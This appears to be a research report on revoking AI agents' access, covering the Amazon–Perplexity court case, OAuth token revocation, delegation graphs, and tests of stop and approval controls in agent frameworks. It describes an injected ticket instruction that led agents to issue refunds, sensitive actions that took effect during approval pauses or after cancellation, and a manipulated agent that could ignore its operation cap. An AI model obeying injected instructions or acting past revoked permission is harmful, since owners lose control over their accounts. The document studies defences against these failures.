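Perplexity argued that customers were using Comet to visit Amazon, just as others use Apple's Safari, so the visits were the customers' and not the software company's. Perplexity also said Amazon had a commercial motive. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon has its own agentic products, so a power to exclude other companies' agents could protect its business as well as its customers.

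#### What the courts have decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had entered the accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation.

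The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Smith concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The customer's browser communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions without contacting Amazon directly. The statute applies to persons, and Smith treated the assistant as a tool.

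The panel also considered that, under Amazon's interpretation, customers who used Comet might be criminally liable for helping Perplexity break the CFAA. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert identified involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

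The ruling did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal, because the panel found that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed Amazon's computers at all. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity had argued as a fallback that even if its agent did access Amazon, account holders had authorised it to see their information.

An earlier Ninth Circuit case favours the website on that question. Power Ventures, a service that brought people's social media contacts together, caused messages to go out through Facebook on behalf of users who had agreed to a promotion. Facebook told it to stop, and the court held Power liable under the CFAA for continuing, even though the users had consented. Smith distinguished the case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

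The court also limited its August ruling to the evidence before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that did amount to access, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. An agent's user may therefore have broken her contract with a website even if the agent's maker has not violated the hacking law.

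Amazon asked the appeals court to intervene again, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon claimed that Perplexity's servers contradicted its statements to the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Evidence about those servers could matter because the August decision relied on Perplexity having no direct contact with Amazon's computers.

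The district judge heard Perplexity's request to dismiss the new complaint on 20 November. Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reported that the judge thought at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported that the judge had narrowed the suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

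#### Blocking an agent without a court order

A website can also block an agent. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Constantin reports that users saw a message saying the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which in her view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

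Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage. If so, Muse works somewhat like the custodian in SUDP. Hiding a customer's password from the agent protects the password but gives Amazon no say over what the agent does in her account.

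For the shop owner, this kind of block would work like a revocation she did not request. If her accounting site introduced one during the invoice job, the agent could lose access with the form half filled in, even though she had not withdrawn her permission. Giving agents separate identities would make such blocks easier. A site could exclude every agent made by a competitor by checking the agent-ID tokens that South and colleagues propose.

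### The case for delegation rights

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that neither the user nor the website should have complete control over this choice. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the privileges she already has. The right has four limits:

- It is revocable, so the user can end the proxy's access.
- It preserves identity, so the agent acts as her representative and does not become the account's owner.
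- It is limited in scope, so the agent cannot do anything that she may not do herself.
- It is specific to the mode of use, so it covers how she exercises an existing right and does not create a new one.

The economic argument is about investment in agents. A user spends time designing workflows, and an agent's maker spends money adapting it to a particular website. If the website can later exclude the agent, the website can demand a large share of the benefits. Users and makers who expect this will invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem.

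Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In an invented example, a user, an agent's maker and a website together create a benefit of 100, and none can create anything alone. If the website can exclude the agent, no pair can create anything either, so all three are essential and each receives about 33.

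Now suppose the user has a protected right to use the agent, so that she and its maker can create 60 without the website's cooperation, while every other pair still creates nothing. The website adds 40 when it joins last, as it does in two of the six possible orders, and nothing in the other four. Its share is

(40 + 40) / 6 ≈ 13

The user and the maker receive about 43 each. They have more reason to invest because they keep more of the benefit.

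This example leaves out the harm that a careless agent could cause to the website or to other people. Zhang and Xu argue that an unconditional right for users would lead agent makers to spend too little on safety, because others bear some of the harm. Automated use can overload a site, make fraud harder to detect and expose other people's data. They therefore prefer "certified delegation". A website could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards for authorisation, revocation, auditing, security and the amount of data it collects, but it could exclude an agent that failed them.

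Who should control an agent depends on the kind of site. Zhang and Xu find the case for user control stronger where much of the value comes from the work of the user and the agent maker, and where people can get around a block anyway. The case for platform control is stronger where the main concern is privacy between members of a social network or the security of infrastructure. Their simulations show how their model behaves with chosen values and do not estimate the effect on Amazon or any other company.

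Websites and agent makers could still disagree about the standards. Amazon might require an agent to identify itself in every request, and Perplexity might reply that Amazon would use this information to degrade its service. A certifier would have to decide which restrictions protect customers and which protect the website's sales.

Most current browser agents would also have trouble proving that they met such a standard. When an agent shares its user's session, the site cannot check that the agent stopped when she withdrew permission, because her own later clicks look the same to the site as the agent's.

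## How soon, and how far, does a revocation take effect?

When the shop owner clicks "Remove access" in her accounting site's settings, she changes a record on one server. Other servers may keep accepting the agent's token until the change reaches them or the token expires. If the agent has shared its access with helpers, they may still have that access after the click.

### From the click to the last server

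OAuth has had a standard way to cancel tokens since 2013. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes access tokens from refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

To cancel a token, the program sends it back to the authorisation server that issued it. The standard is mainly for programs that give up their own tokens, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. A manipulated agent might never do this, but the owner can cancel the underlying grant herself. This cancellation takes effect in stages.

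1. The authorisation server marks the agent's grant as revoked.
2. The change spreads to the site's other authorisation servers. Lodderstedt and colleagues call this wait a "propagation delay", during which some servers have the change and others do not.
3. The agent can no longer exchange its refresh token for a new access token.
4. The servers that hold the accounts stop accepting the access token the agent already has.

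The last stage can take much longer than the others. The standard requires authorisation servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens. A site may therefore cancel the agent's refresh token and leave its current access token working until it expires.

### Checking a token with its issuer

Some access tokens are only references to a record at the authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines how another server can look up that record. The other server sends the token to the authorisation server, and the reply includes an "active" field that is either true or false. Once the owner has revoked the grant, the next lookup returns false and the agent's request fails.

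These lookups add a message to every request. A server can reuse an earlier reply to save time, but Richer warns that this reduces "liveness", because the reply may be out of date.

Other access tokens are self-contained. They include the agent's permissions and an expiry time, so a server can verify them without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works even when the issuer is offline. But revoking the grant does not change the token, so a server that checks only the token will keep accepting it until it expires. The site could send revocations directly to that server, but Lodderstedt and colleagues do not define a standard way to do so.

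| How the server checks a token | How long the token can work after the issuer records the revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | Until the next request | One lookup per request |
| Asks the issuer and reuses each reply for 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | Up to two lookups a minute for each token |
| Verifies a 5-minute token alone | Up to 5 minutes | A new token every 5 minutes |
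| Verifies a one-day token alone | Up to a day | A new token every day |

### How many requests get through

If servers verify a token alone, the number of requests an agent can make after a revocation depends on its speed and the token's lifetime:

E = r × L

The exposure, E = r × L, is the number of requests an agent can make after the owner revokes its access, where r is the number of requests per second and L is the token's lifetime in seconds. With a 300-second token, an agent that makes two requests a second can make 2 × 300 = 600 requests after revocation, and an agent that makes one request every ten seconds can make 0.1 × 300 = 30.

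These figures assume that she revokes access just after the agent receives a new token. If she revokes it at a random point in the token's life, the averages are half these figures, 300 and 15. Shortening the token's life to 60 seconds would reduce the worst cases to 120 and 6 but would require more renewals.

A browser agent that waits for a model between clicks is probably closer to the slower rate, though one click can trigger several requests. Even 30 requests are more than enough to save an invoice or approve a payment.

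### Signals between companies

The owner may sign in to her accounting site through an account with another company, such as her mail provider. If she ends her session with the mail provider, the accounting site can't detect this unless the provider sends it a message.

Shared security signals provide such messages. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, approved three final specifications on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes the Shared Signals Framework as delivering security events between systems, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) as covering changes to sessions, and a third specification as covering changes to account security.

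CAEP (OpenID Foundation, 2025) defines a "session revoked" event, which identifies the session that has ended. The company that receives the event can then reduce access for "human or robotic users". The event does not cut off the agent by itself. If the accounting site's servers verify tokens independently, the site still has to forward the revocation to them or wait for the tokens to expire.

Both companies also have to support the same events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for exchanging them, but a company does not have to support every use in the profile.

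### Why signing out everywhere ends the user's own sessions

A site keeps all of a user's sessions under her name, including her agent's, so a button that signs her out on all devices ends the agent's session along with those in her own browser and on her phone. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a similar command for use between companies. A security tool or identity provider would ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's existing tokens and make her sign in again before issuing new ones.

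Ending all of the owner's sessions is useful after a theft, when she cannot tell who has copies of her credentials. It is a clumsy way to stop one invoice job because it also interrupts her own work. Ending only the agent's session avoids that interruption, but the agent must have signed in separately and the owner must be able to tell which session is the agent's.

### Treating a token as a cached copy

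*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares this problem to cache coherence, which chip designers have already studied. A processor keeps copies of data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When another processor changes the original, the copies are out of date, and the hardware has to discard or refresh them. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it stood when the server issued it, and a revocation changes the original permission.

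Parakhin's model, the Capability Coherence System, records one of four states for each agent and permission: the agent can delegate the permission, holds it alone, shares it with others or has lost it. Intermediate states cover revocations that the authority has sent but the agent has not yet confirmed, since unauthorised operations can happen during that wait. Parakhin uses the model to compare four strategies. In the table, v is the number of operations an agent performs per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

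| Strategy | How an agent loses access | Most operations after a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | The authority notifies every holder and waits for replies | v × network delay |
| Lazy | The agent's permission is due for a fresh check at set intervals | v × (network delay + interval) |
| Lease | The credential expires | v × lifetime |
| Operation cap | The credential runs out after n operations | n |

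The lease row repeats the earlier exposure formula. The eager strategy can be much quicker, but one offline agent can leave the authority waiting for a reply.

Capping the number of operations per credential limits how many an agent can perform after revocation, however fast it works. Suppose an agent has a credential for 50 operations and has used 20 when the owner revokes its access. It can perform 30 more before it has to request a new credential, which the authority refuses. An agent that works twice as fast uses up the 30 operations in half the time but gets no more of them.

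#### The simulations

Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, ran each strategy ten times in three scenarios. The results are average numbers of unauthorised operations.

| Scenario | Eager | Lazy | Lease | Operation cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sales agent, 100 operations per tick | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Ten banking agents working slowly | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Five agents with a sudden burst of activity | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

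The sales agent lost its permission at the start of the run. Its network delay was 5 ticks, its lease lasted 60 ticks and its cap was 50, so three of the four results follow from the formulas. Parakhin also reports an exact match for the lazy strategy, but that calculation uses a delay of 1 tick. With the actual delay of 5 ticks, the formula gives a limit of 2,800, which is above the observed 2,400.

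The banking scenario shows how little a cap can help when agents are slow. Each banking agent had a 50 per cent chance of acting on each tick. The authority revoked access at tick 100 and the leases lasted 120 ticks, so no agent kept a revoked lease for more than 20 ticks. The cap of 60 let some agents continue for longer. In the burst scenario, the leases lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ended after 300, so they could never expire. The cap's 184-fold advantage over leases there depends on those settings.

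#### Combining a cap with an expiry time

A slow agent can hold a capped credential for a long time. At one request every ten seconds, 50 operations last 500 seconds, while a 300-second token would stop the agent after 30 requests. A credential with both limits allows the smaller of the two numbers:

E = min(n, r × L)

With a cap of 50 requests and a lifetime of 300 seconds, the agent that makes two requests a second can make 50 after the revocation, and the slower agent can make 30.

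The cap applies to each credential, so with a cap of 50, an agent with four credentials could perform up to 200 operations. Lowering the cap means more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that renewals add about 2 per cent to the work with a cap of 50 and 10 per cent with a cap of 10.

Software outside the agent also has to keep the count. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent requests a new credential when its own counter reaches zero, but a manipulated agent could ignore its counter. The cap also doesn't distinguish harmless operations from harmful ones, and Parakhin accepts that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. Even a cap of one would let the agent save the invoice after the owner had withdrawn permission, unless the site checked the grant again at the time of the save.

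### When agents share access

Suppose the owner uses a mail agent and a bookkeeping agent. Each has authorised the same invoice reader to open the supplier's invoices, and the reader has passed that access to a scanner that turns images into text.

```
owner --> mail agent ---------+
                              +--> invoice reader --> scanner
owner --> bookkeeping agent --+
```

The owner now cancels the mail agent's delegation to the reader. One rule is to revoke every grant derived from that delegation too. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a monitor that checks agents' actions against a table of grants. Each grant names its holder and purpose, and lists the permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations. The holder can pass on part of a grant but cannot add to it. Before each action, the monitor checks that neither the grant nor any grant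 above it in the chain has been revoked. If a helper starts work after the owner has cancelled the task, the monitor therefore blocks the first action it attempts.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, use a different rule. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one valid path connects it to a root, which here is the owner. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the cancelled one, the agents that lose access are

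lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a path from a root can reach. In the example, the reader and the scanner can still be reached through the bookkeeping agent, so neither loses access.

Whether a rule gives the right result depends on why the owner cancelled the delegation.

| The owner's reason | Revoke everything downstream | Keep access that another path supports |
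|---|---|---|
| The mail job is finished | Wrong: the bookkeeping job loses its reader and scanner | Right: the bookkeeping job continues |
| The reader has followed a hidden instruction | Right: the reader and scanner stop | Wrong: the reader continues through the bookkeeping agent |
| The reader should act only if both agents authorise it | Right: the reader and scanner stop | Wrong: one authorisation is enough |

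Liu and colleagues limit their rule to cases where either authorisation is enough. For a compromised agent, they suggest revoking all its authority instead of a single delegation.

DelegateGuard's rule can be less disruptive than the middle column suggests, because it revokes grants rather than agents. If the reader held a separate grant from each agent, it would lose only the one from the mail agent. But if the reader had created the scanner's grant from that revoked grant, the scanner would lose access even though the reader still had a valid grant.

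*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) warns that keeping a shared agent active is also risky, because the reader agent might finish the cancelled mail job using the bookkeeping agent's permission. Zhu and Wang would let the reader agent continue only after software had explicitly moved its work to a permission that was sufficient without the revoked one.

#### Cancelling several delegations together

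Suppose the owner cancels both delegations to the reader, leaving the reader and the scanner with no path to the owner. The software has to remove both delegations from the graph before it works out who has lost access. If it instead checks each cancellation separately against the original graph and combines the results, it will revoke nobody's access, because in each check the other delegation still connects the reader and the scanner to the owner.

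Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of cancellations in randomly generated graphs. In about 21 per cent of cases, at least one agent kept access it should have lost.

#### Tests of the two rules

To test VERA, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building software with several agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. They then replayed 320 cancellations in which an agent lost one source of authority but still had another valid one. VERA kept the agent active every time, whereas revoking everything downstream always deactivated it.

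The tests also covered revocations that stop at the boundary of the organisation running the agents. For example, if another company ran the scanner, such a revocation could reach the reader but not the scanner. These revocations missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where authority that should have ended had crossed a boundary.

These results confirm that the software applies VERA's rule correctly, but not that users would want that rule, because Liu and colleagues scored every method against it. They also used their own workflows, so the figures do not show how often real agents share authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, VERA took about 2 milliseconds to find who had lost access and 464 milliseconds to verify the signed evidence. Neither figure includes the time to deliver the revocation, which VERA leaves to other software.

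Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, including email sorting and code review. In 45 attacks, they tried to send data to an outside address, give a helper extra authority or act after a revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. They call the test a check that the program follows its rules, since each attack violated one of them.

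In a separate comparison, a worker tried to finish a task after its owner had cancelled it. DelegateGuard stopped the worker in all five cases. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five, because the destination was still on the list.

The researchers also ran 90 longer trials, half of them with attacks, using the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked trials without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All nine leaks were in code review, where the task allowed the agent to post comments that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard checks whether an agent may post there but not whether the comment contains a secret.

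A careless grant weakened the protection much more. Adding one unnecessary outside address to the permitted destinations let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. The other 15 still failed because they relied on revoked grants. Each check took 1 to 2 microseconds. However, the monitor kept its grants in its own table, so the tests did not measure how quickly a revocation would reach another company's servers.

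### Proposals for revoking agents' tokens

The method for cancelling a token and the method for checking one with its issuer are both Proposed Standards of the IETF, the internet's standards body. Neither lets an owner name an agent and revoke everything that agent has delegated.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a command for revoking an agent's authorization. The request would name the agent, give a reason and set a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 would revoke only that agent, and −1 would also revoke all its sub-agents. The request could also suspend an agent for a set time or remove only some of its OAuth scopes. The reply would list the agents affected and any failures. Under the 2013 standard, the server returns the same success code whether it has just cancelled a token or the token was already invalid.

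The proposal, draft-chen-oauth-agent-revocation, is only an individual draft, with an expiry date of 29 October 2026. The IETF's page for its first version, dated 27 April 2026, lists no RFC stream, so it was not on a formal path to publication. Its security section contains only "TBD". Chen and Su also do not specify what should happen to a sub-agent that has authority from someone else, a case that DelegateGuard and VERA handle differently.

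Parecki's proposal for revoking all of a user's tokens is a draft too. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026), also a draft, would record each step of a delegation inside the token. That record could help a server trace where an agent's authority came from, but it would not revoke anything. The IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), an August draft, identifies gaps between what agents need and what OAuth provides, and leaves the extensions needed to fill them to future work.

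## Does revocation stop actions already under way?

Even a revocation that reaches every server at once can come too late to stop an action. Software checks the agent's permission before the action takes effect. If the shop owner withdraws permission in between, the action can still go ahead because it already passed the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

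Revocation can stop an action under way only up to its commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold the action's effect. For the invoice job, this is when the accounting site writes the new entry to its database. Suppose the form is filled in and the agent is about to click "Save". Whether the owner can still prevent the entry depends on when she withdraws permission and where the system last checks it. Each column below assumes that the system makes only that column's check.

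| When the owner withdraws permission | Check when the agent opens the form | Check before each click | Check before the browser sends each request | Check as the site writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form is full, but the agent has not clicked "Save" | Saved | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The click has passed its check, but the browser has not checked the request | Saved | Saved | Blocked | Blocked |
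| The request is on its way to the site | Saved | Saved | Saved | Blocked |
| The site has written the entry | Saved | Saved | Saved | Saved |

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Many frameworks let a person pause a run for approval, reject an action or cancel the run, and some can end a run after a set time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls meet four expectations:

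- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a paused run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the software reports that a run has stopped, the run has no further effects.

No framework formally promises to meet all of these expectations. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls, their documentation and advice to developers. He therefore describes the failures as a mismatch with what people expect and leaves open whether each one is a bug.

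Khan tested LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used no language model, so the failures come from the frameworks and not from a model's choices. Each test was a small program whose actions only added lines to a log, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

| Failure | What it would mean for the invoice | Where Khan found it |
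|---|---|---|
| A parallel step acts during an approval pause | The agent saves the invoice while the owner is deciding, so she can no longer prevent it | All five frameworks that can request approval before an action |
| A resumed run repeats an action | The accounts contain the invoice twice | Both versions of LangGraph, but not the three other frameworks tested for it |
| An action finishes after cancellation | The entry appears after the software has reported the run as cancelled | All six, for at least some kinds of tool |
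| An action finishes after a timeout | The entry appears after the software has reported that time ran out | Both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI requests human input only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. In the timeout test, it kept the caller waiting past the limit, and the action still happened. OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow a time limit on a type of tool it could not interrupt. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the timeout test, so frameworks can avoid CrewAI's timeout failure.

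Khan considers the approval failure the most serious. Frameworks often run independent steps in parallel. If one step requests approval while another saves the invoice, the framework pauses the first and lets the second finish. The framework can't receive the owner's answer until the invoice is saved, so even an instant rejection would be too late.

To find out when actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 that came after the request on the same path did. LangGraph developers can therefore avoid the problem by placing each sensitive action after its own approval request, but the framework doesn't require this.

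#### Runs with real models

Khan then let four models choose the actions in three tasks that had tended to trigger the approval failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while a DeepSeek model had none. LangGraph carried out the sensitive action without waiting whenever a model requested it together with a harmless one, and the models' results differed only because some made such requests more often than others.

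The rate of 215 in 1,200 does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. On customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that Khan did not write, models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But when he gave GPT-4o tasks with two separate effects, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer one that made the same parallel requests would depend on the same framework controls.

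Khan also found 13 public reports of failed stop controls. The failures included repeated work and handlers that kept running after cancellation, but no user reported an action taking effect during an approval pause. Such cases may be rare, or users may not have noticed them.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must consult before it acts. The tool submits its action and performs it only if the gate replies "release". In simplified form, the gate works like this:

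```
function submit(run, action, needs_approval):
    if run is cancelled: refuse "cancelled"
    if action was already released in this run: refuse "duplicate"
    if action was rejected in this run: refuse "rejected"
    if needs_approval: hold action until the owner decides
    else: record action as released, and release it
```

If the owner cancels the invoice job when the form is filled in but not yet saved, any later attempt to save the form fails at the first test. The framework may still be running a tool in the background, but that tool cannot get a release. The gate also does not release a held action if approval comes after the cancellation.

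When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no sensitive action took effect during a pause. The gate also blocked the other failures he had measured in the six frameworks. To test whether it would obstruct ordinary work, he ran 20 τ-bench episodes in which the gate received immediate approval for every change. It released all 20 changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

These results depend on complete mediation, meaning that every effect must pass through the gate. Connecting a Python tool to the gate takes 22 lines of code, but a developer has to find every tool that can cause an effect, because a forgotten tool bypasses the gate. Khan therefore added operating system rules that let a tool's process connect only to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with a network error instead of acting unchecked. Effects through shared files or memory need separate restrictions, which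 Khan also tested.

For a browser agent, whose single "click" tool can have many different effects, the gate would also need a map of requests like ceLLMate's.

#### The injected refund

Khan also tested sensitive requests caused by an attacker's text. A support agent read a customer's ticket containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. In 121 of 400 runs across four models, the agent requested the refund alongside harmless lookups. GPT-4o did so in 95 of its 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

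In all 121 cases, LangGraph issued the refund while it was supposed to be waiting for approval. With SoundGate in place, none of the 400 runs produced a refund. The gate held the refund until a decision arrived, and the test supplied a rejection. The gate did not detect the injection, and it would have released the attacker's refund if a person had approved it.

SoundGate also cannot recall an action after releasing it. If the owner cancels while the request is on its way to the accounting site, the site can still save the invoice. Preventing this requires a check by the site itself.

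### One complete justification

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls such a check commit-time authorization. When a service is about to make a change, it must have at least one complete and current justification for that exact change. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | What the service must establish | Example for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers this exact action | The owner approved this entry and has not withdrawn her approval |
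| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The supplier's record has not changed since she approved |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier step is complete | Her bookkeeper has finished a required review |
| Binding | The request matches what the permission covers | The supplier, amount and account number are the same |
| Eligibility | This run of the agent may still act | She has not cancelled the job |

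Every policy requires a grant and a binding, and includes the other parts when the action depends on them. Because of the binding, an agent with permission to change ticket 42 cannot use it to change ticket 99, even if the permission is live and neither ticket has changed.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket whose version number goes up whenever the ticket changes. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

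| | Is the approval live? | Does it cover version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, only version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A careless program could ask two separate questions: is there a live approval, and is there an approval for the current version? Both answers are yes, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. In logical notation, the program has checked

∀ part ∃ J: the part holds in J

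when permission requires

∃ J ∀ part: the part holds in J

J is a justification. The first line allows a different J for each part, while the second requires a single J that satisfies every part. Santos-Grueiro calls the mistake evidence pooling. It can happen even when every piece of evidence is genuine and current.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, prevents pooling by requiring each service to sign its evidence together with an identifier for the justification. Evidence with different identifiers cannot count towards the same permission. CommitGate still allows an action if one justification becomes invalid but another complete one covers it. Pooling occurred only in cases that he constructed, so his study does not show that existing products make this mistake.

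### Why the check and the write must be one step

A complete justification can become invalid immediately after a program checks it. To prevent this, the service has to make the check and the write atomic, meaning that no other change can come between them. The accounting site could do both in one database transaction:

```
begin transaction, locking the grant record
    if the grant is not live: cancel the transaction and refuse
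    write the invoice entry
commit transaction
```

A revocation that changes the same grant record must take effect either before or after this transaction. If it takes effect first, the site refuses to save the invoice. If it takes effect afterwards, the owner still has an unwanted invoice, but the agent had permission when the site saved it.

Repeating the check just before the write can still let a change through if the approval becomes invalid after the check. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a program reread both the approval and the ticket before sending a change. It caught approvals that were already invalid, but the change went through in all 15 runs where the approval became invalid after the rereading.

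If-Match, an existing web feature, also failed to stop these changes. It lets a server reject a write if the resource has changed since the client last read it. Revoking an approval does not change the ticket, so the version still matches and the server accepts the write.

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the central guarantee that every accepted change has a complete justification when it is accepted. The proof assumes that no write bypasses the protected service, that each check is atomic with its write, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. It covers a mathematical model of the system and does not prove that the Python services implement that model correctly.

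#### Approvals that covered too little

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories to find out whether such failures occur in real products. The advisories cover problems that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Cursor showed users a command without its hidden arguments, and OpenClaw ran an approved command in a different directory.

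In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have invalidated it. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The case closest to the shop owner's was a queued OpenClaw action that still ran after someone tightened the policy.

Faster revocation would not have prevented the 12 cases in which the approval never covered the action. The advisories are also weak evidence of how common these failures are, because Santos-Grueiro selected them for this type of fault and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

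#### The LangChain tests

LangChain, another agent framework, has an approval control that pauses a run before a tool is used. The control does not reread the approval policy or outside data when the run resumes. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models and a ticket service. After a model requested a change, the ticket's owner altered something the approval depended on. LangChain then received the approval and ran the tool.

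Without CommitGate, all 28 writes in these tests went through without valid authority. CommitGate refused all 28 in the matching runs. The models had no turn between the owner's change and the write, so no model could have stopped the write.

The stricter check also interrupted some reasonable work. The test policy tied each approval to the ticket's version number, so a change to a field the model had never read invalidated the approval. In one test, all five models sent two approved writes together. The first write raised the version number, which invalidated the approval for the second. For the shop owner, a similar policy could block a correct invoice because someone had updated the supplier's telephone number.

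Compared with a simpler program that performed the same checks, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and less than a millisecond on average to a full sequence that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures measure the time added by CommitGate's way of handling evidence, not the full delay from adding a permission check to a service that has none.

### When approval and data are in different services

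A single transaction works when the same service stores the permission and the data. But if the owner's identity provider records her approvals and another company runs her accounting site, the site cannot lock the provider's records while it writes the invoice.

In this situation, CommitGate uses a reservation, which works like a lease for one exact action.

1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. It names the action and the version of the data, and it includes an expiry time and a number that works only once.
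2. The agent's software takes the reservation to the service that holds the data.
3. That service checks the reservation and marks it as used in the same transaction as the write.

The reservation prevents the agent from changing the amount or saving the invoice twice. But it can outlive a revocation, because the accounting site does not contact the approval service again. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, the latest possible use is

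τ + 2ε

seconds after issue. With a ten-second reservation, the owner could withdraw permission after one second and the agent could still save the invoice about nine seconds later. Stopping it immediately would require a reservation that the approval service could cancel, or a write that both services coordinated.

The reservation can be short because the approval service issues it after the owner has made her decision. In tests between two cloud machines, 16 programs wrote to separate records. About 97 per cent of the writes succeeded with a limit of 100 milliseconds, and practically all succeeded with 300. The machines were in the same data centre zone, so services further apart might need a longer limit. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation only in simulated time.

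### Work that continues after the agent stops

The agent can also leave work for other programs to finish. Suppose it asks the accounting site to submit the invoice at 6:00, and the owner stops the agent at 5:50. The browser closes, but the site still has the scheduled job.

Zhu and Wang use the word carrier for anything that can keep a permission usable in this way. Carriers include queued messages, timers, reservations and credentials that the agent created from its original one. The usual signs that an agent has stopped do not cover all of these carriers.

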